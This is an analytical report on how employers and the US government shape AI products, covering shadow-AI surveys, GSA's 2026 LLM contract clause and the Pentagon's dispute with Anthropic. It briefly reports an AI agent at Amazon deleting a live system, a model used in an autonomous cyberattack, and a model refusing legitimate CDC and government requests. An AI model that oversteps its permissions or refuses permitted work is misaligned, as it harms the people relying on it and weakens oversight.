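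Microsoft reported that 71% of employees had used unapproved AI tools and that "51% continue to do so every week". Regular use is a better guide to the risk than whether employees have ever used the tools, but the wording is ambiguous. The weekly share was about half the workforce if the 51% refers to all employees, or about 36% if it refers only to those who had used the tools.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason to prefer a broad definition, though that does not make the number false. It sells Copilot to employers, and its UK chief executive used the findings to argue that only "enterprise-grade AI" gives employers the privacy and security they need.

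Surveys published in 2026 used different definitions and produced very different results. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports a survey by BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives a much lower figure for public officials.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
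| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | Microsoft sells AI tools to employers |
| Milburn | 2,000 people, published January 2026 | 86% used AI for work at least weekly; about 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved | BlackFog sells data protection |
| Butler | Government professionals, published July 2026 | 27% used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned | The publisher, Thomson Reuters, sells software to governments |

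The gap between 71% and 27% is a poor measure of how much more private employees disobey than officials, because Microsoft counted anyone who had ever used such a tool and included public employees in its sample. Officials may also face stricter rules or be less willing to admit breaking them.

*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) comes closest to measuring disobedience, with a headline figure of two-thirds of office workers secretly using banned tools. But the article also describes people hiding their AI use from their bosses, which employees might do even when the use is permitted, to take credit for the work. *Shadow AI* (Durbin, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 46% of knowledge workers said they would not give up AI if their employer prohibited it. This is a prediction about their own behaviour, which is easy to make in a questionnaire.

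Measurements of what people actually do are much scarcer. Durbin also cited a finding that organisations are unaware of 89% of AI use at work. A questionnaire could not establish that, because companies cannot report what they do not know about. Netskope's figure for DeepSeek probably reflects real settings, since customers use its software to block the app, but it covers only employers' blocks and not what their staff did next. Similarly, an agency meeting Western Australia's reporting deadline could confirm that it had removed the app from its devices without knowing who had it on a personal phone.

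Even good network records would tend to overstate how well employees obey a ban. If half of a company's chatbot users obey and the other half switch to their phones, chatbot traffic on the company network falls to zero, and the ban appears to have worked completely. A fair test would need to track the same employees on their personal devices too, which few would accept and privacy law might not allow.

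The surveys still suggest that employers can expect a substantial minority of staff to use unapproved tools. The lowest figure is 27%, and most of the likely errors in that survey, such as reluctance to admit use, would make it an underestimate. However, nobody has shown how much a ban reduces this use.

### What disobedience does to a buyer's leverage

Employees who keep using a banned tool only slightly weaken the threat to the developer's revenue. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees refuses a business plan that costs $30 per person per month, so the developer loses $360,000 a year. If 300 employees keep using the tool and 30 of them pay $20 a month for a personal account, the developer recovers $7,200 a year, or 2% of what it lost. It may also get conversations to train on, which have some value, but it still has a strong reason to want the contract.

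Disobedience weakens the employer's bargaining position. If staff obey a ban, the company's alternative to buying a business subscription is having no chatbot, but if they ignore it, the alternative is employees pasting documents into consumer accounts, on terms the company never agreed to. Almost any business subscription is better than that, so the employer has good reason to accept the standard contract quickly and little leverage to negotiate better terms.

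The NCSC advised organisations to aim to reduce shadow AI rather than eliminate it, because they cannot block every tool, and to talk openly with staff about what they want to use. It expected employees to keep adopting new services before anyone had assessed them where security policies "cannot meet business needs". Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, concluded that a stricter ban mostly leads employees to hide their use of banned tools, and that employers should provide an approved tool that is just as good. Heaton's firm advises businesses on technology, so it benefits if they agree, but the argument fits Microsoft's finding that some staff had no approved option.

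Some employers have already done this. In May 2025, Naver's comics company, Naver Webtoon, made the paid business version of Google's Gemini its official AI tool. Staff must complete a security review before using it and may not use the free version, according to Asia Business Daily's *Control Begins at the AI Input Stage*. In June 2026, four months after the reports that Naver had banned OpenClaw, Anthropic announced that Naver had given its entire engineering organisation access to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Neither company linked the two decisions, and Claude Code does a narrower job than OpenClaw. But Naver was evidently willing to pay for an agent from a supplier it could hold to a contract.

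Employees' habits also influence which supplier gets that contract. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used unapproved tools because they were familiar with them from home. The easiest way for an employer to stop this is to buy the business version of whatever staff already use. A developer with a popular free app therefore benefits from shadow AI, and employers may never consider a lesser-known rival with better data terms.

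About a third of the people in BlackFog's survey used free versions of tools that their company had approved, so some were probably working without the protections their employer had negotiated. They may have lacked a licence or stayed logged in to a personal account. To stop this, employers need administrator controls such as single sign-on and blocks on personal accounts, so they have a reason to ask developers for more of these controls.

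An employee who ignores a ban puts the employer at greater risk if the banned tool is an agent. The NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain all the data and privileges the agent holds. Approved agents can also cause damage. At Amazon's cloud business, someone gave an AI agent the wrong permissions, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage (Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026)).

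## The US government's contract clause for language models

The US government buys so much software that it can write its own contract terms and offer the same ones to every supplier, whereas employers that banned DeepSeek or OpenClaw had no contract through which to demand changes. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies to use, wrote such terms for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. It published drafts of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March and 17 June, and the final text took effect on 19 October.

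### GSA as a central buyer

A federal agency that wants a chatbot can order one through a contract the General Services Administration (GSA) has already negotiated, without running its own competition. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA meant the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a long list of approved suppliers with agreed prices and terms. GSA also makes "OneGov" deals directly with the companies that develop software, and MeriTalk reported that the agency planned to standardise the AI terms in them.

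GSA changes its schedule contracts by sending the same modification to every supplier. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned in April that contracting officers, who sign and manage the contracts, rarely grant exceptions, and that GSA can decline to extend a supplier's contract if the supplier has not accepted the change. A company that sells 40 products through one schedule contract could therefore lose the sales of all 40 by rejecting terms meant for its chatbot.

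An agency that wants to change its purchasing regulation normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule. A class deviation lets it depart from the existing regulation for a category of contracts before finishing that process. GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation on 28 September, in an update to memo RGO-2026-01. In an earlier issue of the memo, GSA (2026) explained that such changes apply to new contracts from their effective date, but that contracting officers may use them sooner and can decide whether to add them to contracts already signed. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule after another round of comments.

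Some lawyers object to this method. GovWin IQ's *Is the FAR Overhaul Creating Contractor Compliance Traps?* quotes Sam Finnerty of the firm PilieroMazza, who called earlier GSA deviations an "adopt first, finalize later" strategy that could turn public comment into a rubber stamp. The objection is weaker here because GSA had already taken two rounds of comments on the clause, but suppliers still have to comply with terms that may change again.

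### The March draft and the right to refuse

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The licence resembled the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude, which Anthropic was then disputing.

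Developers restrict their models partly by training them to decline certain requests and partly by adding filters and usage rules afterwards. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. The filters and usage rules were more vulnerable to the clause. For example, if a developer forbade customers to build profiles of individuals from their social media posts, an agency with legal authority to build such profiles could have insisted that the developer lift the restriction.

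In that example, the buyer's demand would reduce wider safety because the people in the profiles, who are not party to the contract, would lose a protection that the developer had given them. A defender of the draft could answer that elected governments, not companies, should decide what agencies may do, and that the law would still have limited those agencies. But the law may not yet cover what a new model makes possible, which would weaken that answer.

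The draft also banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Suppliers had to say whether they had modified a system to comply with a foreign government's rules, presumably including changes made for the EU's AI Act.

GSA gave suppliers two weeks to comment. On 19 March, the day before the deadline, it extended the period to 3 April at industry's request and removed the clause from its planned schedule update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

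### From the drafts to the final text

In June GSA withdrew the broad licence and the rule against refusals. The new licence covered only the work defined in the contract and the commercially available features needed for it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The table shows how other terms changed, based on GSA's March text, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) for June, and Will and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* for the final version.

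| Subject | 6 March | 17 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, unless they are incidental or part of a common commercial product | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Foreign models | Banned, with all foreign components | Suppliers must "maximize" use of models from US companies free of foreign control | Suppliers need not pass foreign-control terms on for fully open models or open-source components |
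| Political bias | Neutral, with no "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Neutral, without the reference to diversity | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the system | Separate terms for four kinds of company | Terms apply to subcontractors that handle government data |
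| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs for breach of the bias rules | Capped, and due only if the supplier fails to fix the problem after written notice | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The terms became easier for suppliers on most subjects. A company with a $4 million order now risks at most $1 million in removal costs. But GSA can now suspend use even without a performance problem. The clause now also expressly covers document and productivity tools, although the June draft had exempted models built into common products such as word processors.

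The data rules were strict from the start. In March GSA prohibited suppliers from using government data to train or improve models for anyone else, or to guide their advertising and sales. Suppliers had to keep the data separate from other customers', limit and log any human access to it, and delete it when the contract ended. The June draft kept the ban on training but protected material the supplier already owned. In his account of the final changes, Will does not mention any weakening of the ban.

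In the final text GSA also defined "government usage context", a term it had used in March without a definition. It means records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, a month of logs showing hundreds of searches about a foreign port by one agency might reveal a planned operation, even though a single search would reveal little.

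### What suppliers asked for and what they got

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, including some from the largest technology companies. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes these companies' objections. Nvidia, a chipmaker that also publishes models, pointed out that the developer of an open-weight model may never see the government's data or deal with the government. The June draft could still have imposed duties on that developer through its customers. Nvidia wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

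In the final text, the terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia requested. GSA conceded less on foreign control. It exempted fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but not models with only public weights. The exemption would leave out some of the best-known models that people call open, such as DeepSeek's R1.

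Companies that build products on other developers' models objected to being held responsible for those models. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for a model it does not control. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), its members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts. The coalition argued that contractors using another developer's model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality or stop the developer from having people review content. GSA left the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause, but asked for "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors.

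PSC, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and softer approach to foreign ownership (PSC 2026). It also asked GSA to phase in the clause, but GSA allowed three weeks between publishing the final text and making it mandatory for new contracts. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the proposal, which GSA did not do.

The government's retreat on political bias cannot be credited to suppliers alone, because two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), had also objected to the "unbiased AI principles" that suppliers had to follow. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of these principles from most of the clause. The final definition of protected usage data closely resembles a test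 that Tillipman had proposed.

GSA told Will that it was integrating the feedback to reduce duplicated work and make the clause commercially workable. That statement and the close match between several requests and the final wording are good evidence that the comments changed the clause. The other cases concern whether a buyer changed a developer's product, but the clearest documented influence here was that of sellers on one of the world's largest buyers.

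### The final duties and the harms they address

| Harm | Supplier's duty or government's right |
|---|---|
| Leak of the buyer's data (confidentiality) | Cloud hosts, technical support and similar services may use government data only as far as the contract requires; usage records that reveal how agencies work count as sensitive |
| Interference with the product (product security) | Supplier must meet the foreign-control terms, which GSA linked to the danger of covert changes to a model |
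| Wrong or slanted answers (reliability) | Supplier must make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and admit uncertainty; it must report worse performance, truthfulness or bias within seven days; government may test for bias and truthfulness |
| Harm to people outside the contract (wider safety) | Supplier must report weaker safety guardrails or behavioural constraints within seven days; government may test for safety |
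| Any of these | Supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours; government may suspend use at any time |

The seven-day notice is the most unusual of these duties. A supplier must tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails (the safeguards that stop it from giving dangerous help) or the constraints on its behaviour. No private buyer in the earlier cases is known to have obtained such a promise. The notice could, for example, be an agency's first warning that an update had made a model more likely to write malware or an AI agent more likely to act without permission.

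The government can receive notice of a change after it has taken effect. The March draft gave suppliers seven days to give notice, starting when they identified the problem. If the same rule applies now, a developer that releases an update on 1 December and discovers on 3 December that it has weakened a safeguard has until 10 December to tell the government. By then, agency staff could have used the updated model for nine days. Whether the developer notices the problem depends on how well it tests its updates.

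The notice duty alone does not set a minimum level of safety, so a developer that weakens a safeguard still complies with the duty if it reports the change on time. The warning goes only to the government, so a hospital at risk from the malware would not hear about it unless the government passed it on. The government can suspend its own use of the model, but other customers can keep using it.

Government testing could reveal changes that a developer missed or failed to report. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to run automated tests at any time on the system as government staff used it, and required suppliers to provide the tools. It also kept the test questions secret, which makes the tests harder to game because developers cannot train their models on the questions, but also means that other customers may learn nothing from the tests. The final text keeps the right to test for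 "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses, but does not require anyone to run a test.

Because safety and political content appear in one list, an official could use the same right to examine whether a model helps with bioweapons or whether it describes climate policy in a way the administration dislikes. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final text left less room for political pressure than the drafts had, though an agency could still try to coerce a supplier. The unrestricted right to suspend use makes an agency's threats more credible, whether it wants political changes or better safeguards.

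### Purchasing or regulation

Legally, the clause is a purchasing condition. It binds only companies that sell to the government through contracts containing it, and a company that dislikes it can decline those contracts. Like any customer, the government can respond to a breach by no longer using the product, ending the contract and recovering some costs. GSA also narrowed the clause to exclude AI that contractors use only internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise. A regulator would have had less reason to make that exception, because AI used internally can still harm outsiders.

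In other ways GSA behaved like a regulator. It published the June draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, held a public hearing and wrote standard terms that override conflicting terms of service. The lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, observed that the June draft's duties applied to developers that had no direct contract with the government. The demands on bias came from an executive order that the president signed in July 2025 to stop agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". PubKGroup's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* summarises the view of the law firm Gibson Dunn that the administration was using contract terms to influence how companies design and govern AI.

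Palantir argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA responded by putting the clause in its own contracts, but many other agencies buy through those contracts, so the clause also affects purchases outside GSA.

The clause is therefore best understood as a purchasing condition with some of the reach of regulation, and its weaknesses come from both. GSA can withdraw a class deviation without asking Congress, so a safety duty in it is less secure than one in a statute. California's SB 53 also applies to developers whether or not the state buys from them. But GSA went from a first draft to a usable clause in less than seven months, and it can suspend a product at once, which a regulator usually cannot do without legal proceedings.

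The government's purchasing habits may limit what the clause achieves. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) interviewed employees of seven US cities and found that AI often reached city governments outside the conventional purchasing process. For example, if a supplier adds an AI feature to software the city already uses, there may be no new contract in which the city can set conditions. Interviews in seven cities cannot show how common this is across the country, and a city has far less bargaining power than GSA.

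Federal agencies could still run into the same difficulty. GSA's clause covers document and productivity tools, which are one of the most likely ways for an agency to acquire a model without noticing. But a contracting officer must still recognise that the model is a "material feature" of the product, and must decide whether to add the clause to a contract signed before October. Someone at the agency must then read the seven-day notices and know enough to judge them. Ordinary security reviews have the same weakness when staff collect documents that nobody has time to examine.

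### One product or a separate government version

Whether the clause helps anyone besides the government depends largely on how developers comply. Other customers benefit if developers improve the model that all their customers use, but not if they build a separate version for agencies.

The data duties give developers a reason to set separate terms for agencies. Developers already offer business customers data terms that consumers do not get, so doing the same for agencies may add little cost. Duties about a model's behaviour are harder to confine to one customer, because training a second model is expensive, but a developer might meet the accuracy requirement through standing instructions that apply only to government users.

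OpenAI's practice points towards a shared model. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to agencies in August through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Kelley noted that one of these models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. The release shows that a serious incident involving harm to outsiders did not keep the models out of government. It came before the final clause, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI responded to the clause.

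Developers will most likely sell agencies the same model as everyone else, with separate hosting, settings and paperwork. Other customers would gain little from the data rules, but they might gain from the notice duty. To comply, a developer has to check whether each update weakens the model's safeguards, and the answer will usually be the same for every customer who uses that model. Some developers may fix a problem before release to avoid reporting it. Once a developer has written the notice, it could also send it to a bank or hospital with almost no extra work, but the clause gives it no reason to do so unless they ask.

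Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommended that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the replacement model and the right to run their own tests. In the March draft, GSA had asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a new version before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 days if it was minor. Zava warned private buyers not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. A single small company would probably fail to get these terms, though a developer that already provides them to the government would find it harder to call them impractical.

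### The first weeks in force

By early December 2026, no developer was on record as having changed a model because of the clause, sent a notice about weakened safeguards or had a product suspended under it. Seven weeks is too short to conclude much from this. GSA had planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in a 6 November update, so many suppliers would have had even less time under it. Notices and test results may also never become public.

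GSA continued to buy from the leading developers. On 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect, Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that agencies would get 40% off the usage price of Claude models. The deal gave Anthropic access to customers across the government but set no minimum purchase. There is no sign that the clause affected the price or that Anthropic changed Claude to get the deal. At most, the agreement suggests that the new terms had not stopped a major developer from selling to the government.

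Some suppliers may still leave GSA's contracts. Companies warned in August that they might sell to agencies by other routes, and after the final text appeared, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said that parts of it could still hamper participation. GSA has not set dates for the formal rulemaking, which will give suppliers another chance to push for changes.

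## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop two restrictions

GSA dropped its draft licence for "any lawful Government purpose" in June 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made a similar demand of Anthropic and did not back down. Anthropic agreed to lift most of its limits on military use of Claude but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Unlike Samsung and JPMorgan, which had wanted more protection from their suppliers, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. When Anthropic refused to drop the last two, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

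### What the military could already do with Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes terms already looser than those for businesses. They allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic could not see.

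The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the military used the model. Dropping them would have released the military from a promise without switching off any filter. Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training.

For two years, officials did not treat these limits as a danger. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

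### From the contract to the removal order

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks.

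Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

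Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

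Accounts conflict on how far the removal went. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But government lawyers later told the California court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

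### The department's case

The department's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument and adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The think tank filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal.

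Michael gave two examples of how such a risk might arise. By his account, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, and a commander under attack could not wait for an answer. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he did not object to that use.

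The department's technical argument changed during the lawsuits. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that a model does not change once installed on military systems, and that the company cannot access it there. The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in the next version.

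This second argument is harder to dismiss, because the military will want newer models and nobody can fully inspect what training has put into them. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A rival that accepts "any lawful use" could hide unwanted behaviour in its models just as easily, so the clause does little to reduce this risk.

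### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. This objection could cease to apply as the technology improves. Anthropic was well placed to raise the objection because a developer knows from its own training and tests where a model tends to fail.

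Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A person might need weeks to assemble one target's records into a picture of their life, but a model could do it for millions of people. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would do little to protect those people if the law already permits the surveillance.

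The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the restrictions would have changed little about its use of Claude in the short term. The department could answer that its plans might change in a war, and that it should not need a company's permission to change them.

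Anthropic's surveillance restriction protected only Americans, and the military could use Claude to analyse intelligence about everyone else. If existing law allows too much surveillance, a better law would protect people more effectively than a company's contract.

On balance, Anthropic was more persuasive about what its model could safely do, while the department was more persuasive about who should make military decisions. Neither argument required a designation, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Switching would have given the department full control over its choice of model without punishing Anthropic.

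### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It sued in both on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. The courts then reached opposite final decisions.

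| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2-1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence purchasing law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
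| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

Judge Lin read the defence law as aimed at covert attacks, and openly refusing a contract term does not resemble one. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible deal, saying "I think we are very close here". Judge Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company.

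Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government had already conceded that no law allowed that order. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law covers even suppliers with good motives. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, and its restrictions had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Katsas found that this was enough to count as manipulation under the statute. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

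Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limit its meaning to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern about the ruling's effect on other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

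Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better. Almost every software supplier controls how its product works, so under Katsas's reading an ordinary licence restriction could become a security risk whenever the department objects to it. But the text includes the words "any person", and courts usually defer to the military on security.

The courts disagreed about what "supply-chain risk" means because they were applying different laws. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The different laws don't explain why the courts also disagreed on free speech, since the Constitution and the events were the same in both cases.

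The evidence on that point is mixed. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports the appeals court's view. But the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks. When Hegseth announced the punishment, he attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because of the company's statements to the press. The refusal probably set off the designation, and anger at the public criticism probably made the government's response harsher.

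After both rulings, the department could bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Other agencies could still use Claude, and military contractors could still use it in unrelated work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The ruling still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

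### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the $200 million agreement. Spread over two years, it was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of the roughly $4.7 billion Anthropic took in during the first quarter of 2026. The designation and accompanying orders threatened far more revenue, because they could drive away customers that also sold to the government.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and military contractors began reviewing their use of Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency. Anthropic feared losing 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion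 dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

That forecast assumed all the measures would take full effect, and Judge Lin suspended many of them within four weeks. By September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses while asking the courts for help, and the one lost contract that the California court described was worth millions.

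Anthropic's overall growth does not suggest lasting commercial damage. The number of enterprises paying it more than $100,000 a year has grown more than twelvefold since September 2025, though sales might have grown faster without the dispute. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform within hours of Trump's order, but in October it expanded its agreement with Anthropic.

The refusal may also have attracted customers who admired it or wanted a supplier that would resist government pressure. Court filings about harm are poor evidence on this point, since Anthropic had no reason to list new business in them. The growth figures can't show whether the refusal attracted customers either, because most new customers probably came for Claude's abilities, especially in programming.

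### How other developers answered

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He was bargaining, so his remark is weak evidence of what those companies had agreed to. It does show that the department could buy from a rival, which left Anthropic with little leverage.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the day Anthropic lost its place there. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to Anthropic's staff.

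Amodei wrote the message as a competitor, within hours of losing the government's business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for its tone and called it an out-of-date assessment. How much a safety layer protects outsiders depends on who controls it. If OpenAI can keep its filters running, the model may refuse a request that the contract permits, but if the department can have the filters removed, the layer adds little to the limits already in the law.

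Employees of rival developers OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, but only in a personal capacity. Other organisations also filed briefs, but neither company did.

Anthropic's refusal could also achieve less for the public because the military has other suppliers. A restriction on Claude does not help an American whose records the military wants to search if another model can do the search. A law against such surveillance would protect that person whichever model the military used.

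### Other buyers who want fewer refusals

A safeguard that protects only outsiders makes a tool less valuable to the buyer if it also blocks work the buyer wants done. Suppose a restriction prevents 3 units of harm to outsiders but blocks work worth 1 unit to the buyer. The buyer gains 1 unit if the developer removes the restriction, even though outsiders lose 3. Buyers can therefore push developers to weaken protections for outsiders as well as to strengthen them. The Pentagon had a military use for looser terms and unusual power to punish a refusal.

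Some requests for fewer refusals do not endanger the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that Anthropic's commercial model refused some of its prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but staff at a disease agency may need to ask about dangerous pathogens, which a developer has good reason to stop its model from discussing with strangers. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to let the CDC use the model for its work without relaxing the safeguard for everyone. There is no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

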